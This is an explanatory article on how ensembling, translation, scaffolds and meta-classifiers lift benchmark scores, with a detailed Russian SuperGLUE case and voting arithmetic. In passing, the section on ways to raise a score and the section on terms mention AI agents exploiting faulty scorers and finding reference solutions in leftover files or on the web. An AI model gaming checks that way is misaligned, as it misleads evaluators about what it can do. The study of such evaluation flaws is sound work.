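# How ensembles, machine translation and meta-classifiers raise benchmark scores without better underlying models

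## What a leaderboard score measures and what can raise it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks entries by their benchmark score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test datasets plus performance metrics that represent a task or ability. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* adds a third component, a way to aggregate the results into one number.

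Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that leaderboard rank also correlates with commercial adoption.

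### A small invented test

Suppose a university group writes two tasks to compare how well AI systems read Finnish. The first has ten short passages, each with a yes-or-no question. The second has twenty product reviews, and the system has to find the four that contain a complaint. A real benchmark would need far more than thirty items, but using so few keeps the arithmetic short.

The group also publishes several hundred other examples of both tasks, with the right answers, as training data. An entrant typically starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on the Finnish examples. Many recent models skip fine-tuning and work from instructions alone. The thirty test items form the held-out test set. Entrants can download the passages and reviews, but the organisers withhold the answers because an entrant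 could otherwise score 100 by copying them.

For the passages the natural measure is accuracy, the share of items a system gets right. Model A answers eight of ten correctly, so its accuracy is 80%. Accuracy works badly for the reviews. A program that answers "no complaint" twenty times in a row is right sixteen times, which also makes 80%, and it has found nothing. The group therefore scores the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged reviews that really contain a complaint) with recall (the share of complaints that the system flagged):

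F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model A flags five reviews and is right about three. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. Its F1 is about 0.667, or 66.7 on a scale of 100, compared with zero for the lazy program.

The leaderboard then shows the multi-task average, here (80 + 66.7) / 2 = 73.3. This average is convenient but slightly odd, since it combines accuracy with F1 and gives ten passages the same weight as twenty reviews. Russian SuperGLUE, a real benchmark of language understanding in Russian, averages nine tasks. *Russian SuperGLUE 1.1* (Fenogenova, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2022) reports that the benchmark's smallest test set has 154 items and its largest has 18,892. Both tasks are scored by accuracy and each counts for a ninth of the overall score, so one more correct answer in the smaller task raises that score more than a hundred times as much as one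 in the larger task.

To enter, a team runs its system on the test items and uploads a file of predictions. The organisers' server compares the file with the hidden answers and returns a score for each task and an overall score. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (2021) describes this procedure for the Russian benchmark and reports using it to submit answers from simple hand-written rules. The file doesn't show how an entrant produced its predictions, so the server scored these answers like any others.

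Readers mostly look at the order of entries on a leaderboard, with some justification. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt observes that accuracies rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, while rankings often do. Researchers trained the main image-recognition designs of the 2010s from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately noisy dataset that matched ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. However, this evidence concerns individual model designs, and a leaderboard entry may be something else, such as an ensemble of several models.

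### Underlying model, combined entry, product

A leaderboard row usually has one name, but its score can belong to an underlying model, a combined entry or a product. An underlying model is a single trained model whose answers the entry uses. A combined entry merges, selects or pre-processes the work of one or more underlying models. A product is what a company serves to its users, with the tools, safeguards and settings it has chosen.

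A model can only be tested through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, retries and code that gives the model each item, extracts an answer from its reply and handles replies that break off. For simple question-and-answer tests, the choice of harness seems to matter little. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Different prompts and sampling settings gave one model average scores between 74% and 80%, but with so few questions, those differences were not statistically significant.

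When a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, its score can vary widely with the scaffold, the part of the harness that runs the agent. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, for which a system must write a repair that passes the project's tests. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 134 public submissions to it in *Coding Agents Have Converged*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine different scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. By comparison, the top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard were within 8.8 points of one another.

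The scaffolds don't explain all of that spread. The teams differed in effort and in when they submitted, and Liu and colleagues call their finding an association. One team's scaffold, with the same model, scored 198, 277 and 314 in three submissions. The submissions also date from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI notes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Even so, these figures make it hard to treat the score as a measure of Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone.

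*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) concludes that two such scores compare systems, not models. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and distinguish three ways researchers read the same score. They treat it as a property of the model when comparing papers, of the benchmark when tracking the field's progress, and of the agent when choosing what to deploy. Zhang and colleagues consider only the last reading well defined. Their argument covers long tasks and models of similar strength, and the GPQA-Diamond result suggests that it would be too strong for short questions.

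An ordinary harness sends each item to the model once and records the reply, so we can reasonably attribute the score to the model. If the harness runs the model five times and takes a vote, or has another program translate the item first, the result is a combined entry. A search subagent, a helper that looks things up for the main agent, is a borderline case. Zhang and colleagues describe one that added 2.1 to 2.2 points on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with everything else unchanged, which was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

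A company may also put several models behind one product name or sell one model under several names. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. In Fable 5, safeguards pass queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This would barely affect scores on most tests, but on a test full of cybersecurity questions the two products could get quite different scores, and part of Fable 5's score would come from Opus 4.8's answers. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading products to find out what AI can do at its best.

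### Lift

The gain from combining needs a measure of its own. Lift is the score of a combined entry minus the score of its best underlying model on the same test, in percentage points. For an entry C that uses models M₁ to Mₖ, with S for the score:

lift(C) = S(C) − max{S(M₁), …, S(Mₖ)}

A second model, Model B, answers only six of the ten passages in the Finnish test correctly, but it flags four reviews and is right about three, which gives an F1 of 75 and an average of 67.5. An entrant submits Model A's answers for the passages and Model B's for the reviews. The new average is (80 + 75) / 2 = 77.5, and the lift is 77.5 − 73.3 = 4.2 points. Neither model has improved, and the lift on each task separately is zero, so the whole gain comes from the averaging.

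The subtraction uses the best underlying model because almost any combination looks good compared with its weakest member. Someone must also have tested that best model alone, and outsiders often cannot tell which model to test. Only 61 of the 134 submissions that Liu and colleagues examined had a single usable label for the model.

An entry that only chooses among its models' answers cannot solve a problem that all of them failed, which limits how much it can raise the score. The two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 problems, and at least one of them solved 414. A selector that always picked a correct answer from the two would therefore gain 18 problems, or 3.6 points. At least one of the top ten entries solved 449 problems, so choosing among all ten could add up to 10.6 points. Real selectors gain less because they sometimes pick a wrong answer.

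Chance can also raise a score. On the Finnish test, one passage is worth five points of the average, so a gain of 4.2 points is less than the effect of one lucky answer. Larger benchmarks reduce this problem but don't remove it. Liu and colleagues compared neighbouring entries in the SWE-bench Verified top thirty using McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that one entry solved and the other did not. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs, whose scores typically differed by one problem. On that leaderboard, a one-point gain can move an entry past several others and still be too small to distinguish from chance.

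### Ways to raise a score

An entrant who wants a higher score on the Finnish test has roughly six options.

- Build a better model. With more Finnish text in its training, Model A might get nine passages right instead of eight. Gordienko and colleagues mention a practice close to this, "training on the test task", in which developers use what they know about the tasks to prepare the model, without any actual test items.
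- Combine models, as in the entry that drew on both A and B, or merge several runs of one model.
- Change the inputs. If Model A reads English better than Finnish, the entrant can translate the passages and ask it the questions in English.
- Tune the entry to leaderboard feedback, the scores that come back after each submission. An entrant who changes the answer to passage seven, resubmits and sees the accuracy go from 80% to 90% has learned one of the hidden answers. Selection among many variants works on the same principle. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, cite the case of Meta's Llama 4 team, which tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous models.
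- Benefit from contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It differs from combining models or changing their inputs because it alters the underlying model itself, which can then recall an answer instead of working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the problem grew sharply worse in the autumn of 2026 and has reached base models, the versions that exist before any fine-tuning.
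- Exploit a faulty scorer, which differs from the techniques treated here because the points come from an error in the marking and the entry need not answer the question at all. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an audit of ten widely used agent benchmarks that found at least one major flaw in each, and reached near-perfect scores without attempting the tasks.

An entrant can use several of these at once, and the final score does not show how much each contributed. Lift, which subtracts a single model's score from the combination's, separates out some of them. Contamination inflates a model's score both on its own and inside a combination, so the subtraction removes much of that inflation. Lift still includes gains from tuning to leaderboard feedback, because the entrant usually tunes the combination and leaves the single models unchanged.

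### "Benchmark gaming" and "benchmark hacking"

Benchmark gaming means raising a score without improving the ability that readers take the score to measure. Authors define the term differently. Gordienko and colleagues apply it to any strategic action that improves a particular model's leaderboard position. Taken literally, this would include honest work on a better model by a team that wanted first place, though their analysis deals only with training on benchmark data. Gevers and colleagues define gaming as pursuing a metric in place of real understanding or robust ability, which is closer to the definition above.

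"Benchmark hacking" is an even looser term. In *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (April 2026), Qiu, Yu and Xu use it for human contestants tuning a model to score highly without improving how well it generalises beyond the contest's criteria. By September they had retitled the paper *Performance Manipulation* and given the contestants' behaviour that name. The paper now uses "benchmark hacking" as another name for AI agents exploiting a badly specified objective. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, uses the term similarly, for agents that find the reference solution in leftover project files or on the web.

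Fenogenova and colleagues use "benchmark hacking" in a different sense. They describe how the best score among Russian-based models rose by 15% through ensembling, automatic translation and a meta-classifier (a second model that learns how much weight to give the others), and in the next paragraph they hope that new benchmarks will outpace "benchmark hacking". The entrants combined existing models, and every answer was still an attempt at the question. No agent found an answer key, and nobody trained on the test. Whether this also counts as gaming depends on what the reader thinks the score measures.

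## A documented case: the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard

Fenogenova and colleagues attribute the 15% rise on the Russian SuperGLUE leaderboard to ensembling, automatic translation and a meta-classifier. They maintain the benchmark, which follows the design of the English SuperGLUE, and their paper prints the leaderboard with every task score. Readers can therefore see roughly where the rise came from, although the team that achieved it seems never to have published its method.

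### The nine tasks

- TERRa presents two pieces of text and asks whether the second follows from the first.
- RCB is similar but has three possible answers: the second text follows, it contradicts the first, or neither.
- LiDiRus also asks whether one sentence follows from another. Its 1,104 pairs are translations of an English diagnostic set, and it comes with no training examples.
- PARus describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects. If the guests hid behind the sofa, was it a surprise party or a birthday party?
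- RUSSE shows the same word in two sentences and asks whether it has the same meaning in both. The Russian word *luk*, for example, can be an onion or a bow.
- RWSD tests pronouns. If a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, does "it" mean the suitcase?
- DaNetQA has yes-or-no questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- MuSeRC has questions that require information from several sentences of a passage, and the system must mark every correct answer among the options.
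- RuCoS gives a news story and a sentence with a name missing, which the system must fill in.

Five of the tasks use accuracy alone. LiDiRus uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives 0 for uninformed guessing. RCB, MuSeRC and RuCoS each use two measures, which the organisers first average into one task score.

### Golden Transformer and the 15%

The entry that raised the best result by 15%, which Fenogenova and colleagues don't name, was almost certainly Golden Transformer, from a team called Avengers Ensemble. It led the machine entries with 0.679, ahead of RuGPT3XL, a Russian text-generating model, with 0.535. Humans scored 0.811. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* describes the entry at 0.679 as an ensemble of Transformers, the type of neural network behind most modern language models.

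Golden Transformer's lead of 14.4 percentage points over RuGPT3XL also fits the "15%" figure. That figure presumably means percentage points, because the relative increase would be 27%.

Both averages can be checked from the task scores. Golden Transformer's paired scores were 0.406 and 0.546 on RCB, 0.941 and 0.819 on MuSeRC, and 0.92 and 0.924 on RuCoS, which average 0.476, 0.880 and 0.922. With the tasks in the leaderboard's order, from LiDiRus to RuCoS, the calculation is:

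(0 + 0.476 + 0.908 + 0.880 + 0.871 + 0.587 + 0.545 + 0.917 + 0.922) / 9 = 6.106 / 9 = 0.678

The missing thousandth is probably rounding, since the leaderboard gives one of the RuCoS scores to only two decimal places. The same calculation for RuGPT3XL gives:

(0.096 + 0.360 + 0.676 + 0.643 + 0.573 + 0.565 + 0.649 + 0.590 + 0.6675) / 9 = 4.8195 / 9 = 0.5355

### Task by task

The table compares Golden Transformer with the best other machine entry on each task, after averaging the paired measures.

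| Task | Golden Transformer | Best other machine entry | Difference in points | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | 0.000 | 0.231 (RuGPT3Large) | −23.1 | 0.626 |
| RCB | 0.476 | 0.468 (RuBERT conversational) | +0.8 | 0.691 |
| PARus | 0.908 | 0.676 (RuGPT3XL) | +23.2 | 0.982 |
| MuSeRC | 0.880 | 0.694 (MT5 Large) | +18.6 | 0.613 |
| TERRa | 0.871 | 0.654 (RuGPT3Large) | +21.7 | 0.920 |
| RUSSE | 0.587 | 0.729 (RuBERT conversational) | −14.2 | 0.805 |
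| RWSD | 0.545 | 0.669 (seven entries tied) | −12.4 | 0.840 |
| DaNetQA | 0.917 | 0.657 (MT5 Large) | +26.0 | 0.915 |
| RuCoS | 0.922 | 0.668 (RuGPT3XL) | +25.4 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.678 | 0.605 | +7.3 | 0.811 |

Golden Transformer's lead came from five tasks: PARus, MuSeRC, TERRa, DaNetQA and RuCoS. Compared with RuGPT3XL, its scores on these tasks raised its average by 15.0 points, while its scores on the other four lowered it by a total of 0.7. It also scored above humans on MuSeRC, RuCoS and DaNetQA, although the margin on DaNetQA is only one or two questions out of 805.

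It did worse on LiDiRus, RUSSE and RWSD than entries far below it on the leaderboard. Two of these results look like placeholders. Giving the most common answer to all 18,892 RUSSE items scores exactly 0.587, and giving a constant answer on LiDiRus scores 0. I suspect the team filled in these two tasks with a constant answer and worked on the others, but nobody has confirmed this.

RWSD looks more like an attempt that failed. "False" is the right answer to 103 of its 154 test items, so a program that always answers "false" scores 0.669. Golden Transformer got about 84 right. The training examples split almost evenly between true and false, so they didn't show that most of the test answers would be "false". Always answering "false" would have raised the entry's overall score by 1.4 points. Also matching the best rivals on RUSSE and LiDiRus would have brought it to about 0.734.

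Scores this uneven raise the question of whether a plain average is the right summary. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argue that it isn't. Both also worked on Russian SuperGLUE. They recalculated several leaderboards with other averages, including the geometric mean, which penalises very low scores more heavily:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

On GLUE, the easier predecessor of SuperGLUE, this moved humans from sixteenth place to first. Golden Transformer's geometric mean is zero because one of its nine scores is zero. That is too harsh, since the team may have skipped that task, and Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge that such averages work poorly with zero and negative values. Without LiDiRus, the geometric mean is 0.740 for Golden Transformer and 0.581 for RuGPT3XL, so Golden Transformer's lead doesn't depend on the choice of average.

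### What simple rules can score

A high average score could still partly reflect weaknesses in the tasks. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* tested how well a program could score without a language model. The researchers searched the training data by hand for superficial patterns, turned them into rules and tested these on the validation sets, which are labelled examples set aside for this purpose. Where no rule applied, the best version of their program gave the most common answer.

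Some of the patterns were strong. In the DaNetQA validation set, every question that began with the Russian for "does it belong to" had the answer "no". In MuSeRC, an answer option that shared no words with the passage was wrong 89% of the time. Other rules were barely better than guessing. In TERRa, when the first text had more than 32 words, the second followed from it in 60% of cases.

The rules scored 0.468 overall, against 0.495 for Multilingual BERT, a neural model trained on text in many languages. The rules did slightly better than Multilingual BERT on RCB, MuSeRC and DaNetQA, and tied with it on RWSD. Random guesses in the same proportions as the training answers scored 0.385. A score of around 0.5 on this leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that a model understands Russian. The researchers suspect that the neural models rely on similar patterns, but say they have no direct proof.

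The rules beat Golden Transformer on LiDiRus, RUSSE and RWSD, a third of the benchmark. On the five tasks behind its lead, however, the rules averaged 0.476 and Golden Transformer averaged 0.900. The rules were close to chance on PARus and scored only about 0.26 on RuCoS. Simple rules of this kind therefore can't explain Golden Transformer's results on those five tasks, though the ensemble may have found subtler patterns than people could find by hand.

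### How much came from combining

Fenogenova and colleagues don't say which technique was used for which task. They also report no ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure its effect. The *Golden Transformer* page on Papers With Code 2, a community archive of benchmark results, lists the entry's scores but no paper. The benchmark's separate table for speed and memory use has no figures for the entry. We don't know how many models Golden Transformer contained or which ones.

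As a rough check, taking the best machine entry other than Golden Transformer for each task would give an average of 0.605, shown at the foot of the table. That is about halfway between RuGPT3XL's score and Golden Transformer's, even assuming the team knew in advance which model would do best on each hidden test. Picking among models like those on the leaderboard therefore can't explain the whole rise. The rest would have to come from merging answers within a task, from translation, or from stronger models that nobody had entered on their own.

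Translation could plausibly explain at least some of the gain, since it would have let the team use English models. Shavrina and Malykh reproduce the English SuperGLUE scores from May 2021, when the leading model, DeBERTa, scored 98.4 on the English original of PARus and 90.4 on the English counterpart of DaNetQA, two of the tasks on which Golden Transformer gained most. But on RWSD, Golden Transformer did worse than giving the same answer every time, even though DeBERTa scored 95.9 on the English counterpart, so either the team didn't translate that task or translation didn't help.

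The 14.4 points are also not a reliable measure of lift, because they measure Golden Transformer's lead over the next row, which may not be its best underlying model. RuGPT3XL was a weak comparison because it worked from a few examples without fine-tuning. Some of the other entries scored well below what their models could achieve.

In *A Family of Pretrained Transformer Language Models for Russian*, Zmitrovich, Abramov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several older models as baselines for their own. Multilingual BERT scored 0.80 on RuCoS with their fine-tuning, compared with 0.29 on the 2021 leaderboard. They also fine-tuned XLM-R-large, a multilingual model from 2020 that was missing from that leaderboard, and it averaged 0.639.

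XLM-R-large alone thus came within 4.0 points of Golden Transformer. If the ensemble included an equally well-trained XLM-R-large, combining models added at most 4.0 points, less than a third of the ensemble's 14.4-point lead on the leaderboard. If its members were weaker, combining them could have added much more. I think the 4.0-point figure deserves more attention than it has had, because a reader of the 2021 leaderboard could easily attribute the whole lead to ensembling.

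Even so, a gain of four points would hide large differences between tasks. Golden Transformer beat XLM-R-large by 39.8 points on PARus and 18.0 on DaNetQA, but lost most of this advantage on the three tasks where it did badly.

### When single models caught up

Single models had overtaken Golden Transformer by September 2023, the date of the leaderboard scores that Zmitrovich and colleagues cite. Their comparison omits Golden Transformer, but seven of the models in it average above its 0.679, from ruRoBERTa-large at 0.681 to their own FRED-T5-XL at 0.752. FRED-T5-XL has 1.74 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on a mixture of the tasks and then fine-tuned it on each one, without combining its answers with those of other models.

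| Task | Golden Transformer | XLM-R-large | FRED-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDiRus | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.465 |
| RCB | 0.476 | 0.396 | 0.529 |
| PARus | 0.908 | 0.510 | 0.818 |
| MuSeRC | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.840 |
| TERRa | 0.871 | 0.791 | 0.869 |
| RUSSE | 0.587 | 0.770 | 0.817 |
| RWSD | 0.545 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| DaNetQA | 0.917 | 0.737 | 0.882 |
| RuCoS | 0.922 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| Published overall score | 0.679 | 0.639 | 0.752 |

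FRED-T5-XL moved ahead because it scored higher on LiDiRus, RUSSE and RWSD and, by a smaller margin, on RCB. Golden Transformer still had the higher score on the other five tasks, and none of the 22 models that Zmitrovich and colleagues compare matches it on any of them. FRED-T5-XL was only 0.2 points behind on TERRa, and YaLM, a model from the Russian company Yandex, was only 0.4 behind on RuCoS. Golden Transformer, a combined entry from 2021, therefore kept its lead on these five tasks for at least two years, while its rank by average score fell.

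Progress on RWSD was slower still. Of the 22 models, 21 scored 0.669, the score a model gets by answering "false" every time, and the other did worse. FRED-T5-XL beat Golden Transformer by 12.4 points on this task, apparently without solving the problem it was meant to test. That margin added 1.4 points to FRED-T5-XL's overall lead.

FRED-T5-XL's scores also depended heavily on fine-tuning. MERA, a newer Russian benchmark, tests models using written instructions, without training them on each task. MERA's *FRED-T5 1.7B* (2024), the results page for the same model, lists scores of 0.498 on PARus and 0.5 on RWSD, no better than random guessing. The model's overall score was 0.191, though the submission left out some required tasks.

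## Ensembles: why merged answers score higher than any single model

An ensemble merges answers from several models, or from several runs of one model, into a single answer. Most ensembles of language models do this by majority voting, probability averaging, repeated sampling or synthesis by a judge model.

### Four ways to merge answers

In majority voting, each model answers the question separately, and entrants submit the answer that more than half of the models gave. If a question has many possible answers, entrants often accept a plurality, so two votes out of five can win if the other three all differ. The vote-counting program has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, so voting works best for multiple-choice and numerical questions.

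Probability averaging also accounts for how strongly each model favours an answer. Suppose three models give "yes" a probability of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.45. A majority vote gives "no", two to one. Averaging gives "yes", with a probability of 0.58, because the first model's probability is much further from 0.5 than the others. This helps if the models' probabilities are reliable, but does harm if one model gives a wrong answer a very high probability.

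A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the program has to average at every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, set out the standard procedure. Each model Mᵢ reads the text so far, x, and gives every possible next token y a probability. The program averages these using weights λᵢ that add up to one:

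P(y | x) = λ₁M₁(y | x) + … + λₙMₙ(y | x)

It then draws a token from P, adds it to the text and starts again. Fu and colleagues prove that a procedure that needs less computation has the same effect: pick one model at random for each token, with probabilities λᵢ, and draw the token from that model. This ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster. So if the answer is a single token, drawing it from the average is right no more often than drawing it from a randomly chosen member. To correct errors on such questions, the program has to take the most probable token, as in the yes-or-no example.

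Repeated sampling needs only one model. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and answers. In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a program runs the model on the question several times and submits the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

In synthesis, several models called proposers answer the question in full. A program then pastes their answers into a prompt for another model, the aggregator, which writes a new answer. The prompt in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a warning that some answers may be biased or incorrect. An aggregator can take facts from one answer and structure from another. It can also be right when every proposer was wrong, which is impossible in a vote.

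### The arithmetic of voting

Take three models that each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and suppose that their errors are independent, so that one model's failure on a question makes the others no more likely to fail. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways of choosing the model that fails. The majority is right in both cases:

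0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote therefore scores 78.4%, a lift of 8.4 points. For an odd number n of independent models with accuracy p, the formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. Five models at 70% accuracy give 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or 83.7%. As n grows, the result approaches 100% for any p above one half, which is Condorcet's jury theorem.

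Now let the three models behave identically on half the questions and independently on the other half, with 70% accuracy on each half. Voting changes nothing where they behave identically:

0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.784 = 0.742

The gain is halved. Adding more models helps only a little, because five reach 76.8% and the score cannot exceed 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 85% however many are added.

Voting over repeated samples from one model has a similar limit, since the samples share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, again averaging 70%. Voting over three samples raises its accuracy on the easier questions to 89.6% but lowers it on the harder ones to 21.6%, for 76.0% overall. With very many samples, the vote gets almost every easier question right and almost every harder one wrong, so overall accuracy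 approaches 80%.

### The ambiguity decomposition

When the predictions are numbers, an exact formula gives the value of disagreement. Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published this "ambiguity decomposition" in 1994. Let f₁ to fₙ be the members' predictions, y the true value, and f̄ the average prediction with weights wᵢ that add up to one. Then:

(f̄ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their average disagreement, measured as squared distance from the ensemble's prediction. This follows from writing each fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and taking the weighted average. The cross terms vanish because the members' deviations from f̄ average to zero.

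For example, two models predict 18 and 24 degrees for a day that reaches 20. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The mean prediction is 21, three degrees from each prediction, so the disagreement is 9. The ensemble's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1, better than either model's.

Disagreement can't be negative, so averaging never does worse than the average member, but it can easily do worse than the best one. If the first model had predicted exactly 20, the mean would have been 22, with a squared error of 4 instead of zero. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee lift, which compares an ensemble with its best member.

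Merging can lower the score when answers are simply right or wrong. A majority vote of three independent models, each 40% accurate, scores 35.2%, lower than any of them alone.

### When voting lowers accuracy

Voting can also score lower than the best member alone, even when every member is better than chance. Suppose Model A is right 90% of the time and Models B and C are each right 60% of the time, all independently. B and C correct a mistake by A on 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6% of questions, but they outvote a right answer from A on 0.9 × 0.4² = 14.4%. The vote therefore scores 79.2%, which is 10.8 points below Model A alone.

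More generally, if A has accuracy p and the other two have accuracy q, the vote beats A only when:

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)²

With A at 90%, both of the others must be above 75%.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses a formula for three models that holds whether or not their errors are independent:

lift = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

B is the best member's accuracy, D is the share of questions that both models in a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. A vote fails when at least two models are wrong. The three pairs' joint failures add up to 3D, but this triple-counts the questions that all three models get wrong, so the formula subtracts 2F.

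Kim then tested every trio from pools of 20 to 30 language models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the trio's vote beat its best member in 404 of 4,060 trios, or 9.95%. The share was 4.68% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.61% on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several documents. On average, the vote scored below the best member on all three benchmarks, by 2.7 to 7.1 points. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. Voting overturned the best member's right answers about three to four times as often as it corrected its mistakes.

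These figures understate how useful voting can be. Many of the trios combined models of very different ability, which a sensible entrant would avoid. Kim also identified the best member from the same questions used to test the vote, whereas an entrant has to guess which model will do best. Choosing the best member on half the questions and testing on the other half raised voting's success rates to about 16%, 13% and 3%, but voting still lost most of the time.

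Synthesis has a similar weakness. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* that adding a weak proposer can lower the aggregator's accuracy. They also found cases where a proposer that was weak by itself helped the aggregator most, so an entrant can't just pick the highest-scoring models.

### Models make the same mistakes

Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models in one dataset and 71 in another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Coming from the same company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement in the larger dataset and 2.2 points more in the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which reduces the benefit of combining the strongest models, the ones entrants most want to use.

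Voting gives the wrong answer when most models make the same mistake. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, including 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked at random among a question's nine wrong options, the most popular one would typically have attracted about 23% of them. Instead, all 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six others.

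Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often newer models all miss the same question. All 67 models in the study missed the same 17 of 330 competition problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. But for each multiple-choice question from GPQA-Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, and all the models missed the same 10. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can make an ensemble's potential look greater than it is.

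Entrants often look for pairs of models whose errors are weakly correlated, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a larger group fails together. A four-question test shows why this matters. In Group X, all three models miss question 1, and each misses one other question that the other two get right. In Group Y, all three get question 1 right, and a different pair misses each of the remaining questions. Every model in both groups scores 50%, and every pair fails together on exactly one question, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. Yet Group X scores 75% by majority vote and Group Y scores 25%, because the pairs in Group X all fail together on the same question, while each pair in Group Y fails together on a different one.

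Correlation can also be misleading because it depends on how accurate the models are. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) found that the raw correlation between two models' correct answers explained at most 9% of the variation in ensemble lift. A correlation adjusted for accuracy explained 67% on SuperGPQA, the dataset Ali used for calibration.

### From GLUE to Mixture-of-Agents

On older language benchmarks, ensembles typically added a point or two. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, built ensembles of 15 fine-tuned models for eight tasks, most of them from GLUE and SuperGLUE. The best single model for each task had an error rate of 15.5% on average. The ensembles reduced errors by 5.8% to 11.9%, or roughly 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. Using more than 15 models added little.

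A mixture of model types outperformed copies of the best type only when the better models got more weight. Fifteen copies of the best type, fine-tuned with different random seeds, reduced errors by 9.6% when they voted. Three copies each of five types reduced errors by only 6.5% by voting, because the mixture included weaker models. Replacing the vote with a meta-classifier that gave the better models more weight increased the mixture's reduction to 11.9%.

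Mixture-of-Agents seemed to offer much larger gains. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 compares the system's response with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. The main score is the share of comparisons the system wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Six openly available models answered in three layers. After the first layer, the models received the previous layer's answers, and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat wrote the final response. The mixture scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

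GPT-4o was not part of the mixture. The best member, WizardLM 8x22B, scored 51.3% alone, 13.8 points below the mixture. But the result reverses without the length correction: WizardLM scored 62.3% and the mixture 59.8%, 2.5 points lower. The corrected score is probably the better guide because it follows human preferences closely.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the mixture needed different models. In a two-layer version, the aggregator scored 47.8% with one proposed answer, 56.7% with six from a single model and 61.3% with one from each of six models. Sampling more answers thus added 8.9 points, and drawing them from different models added another 4.6.

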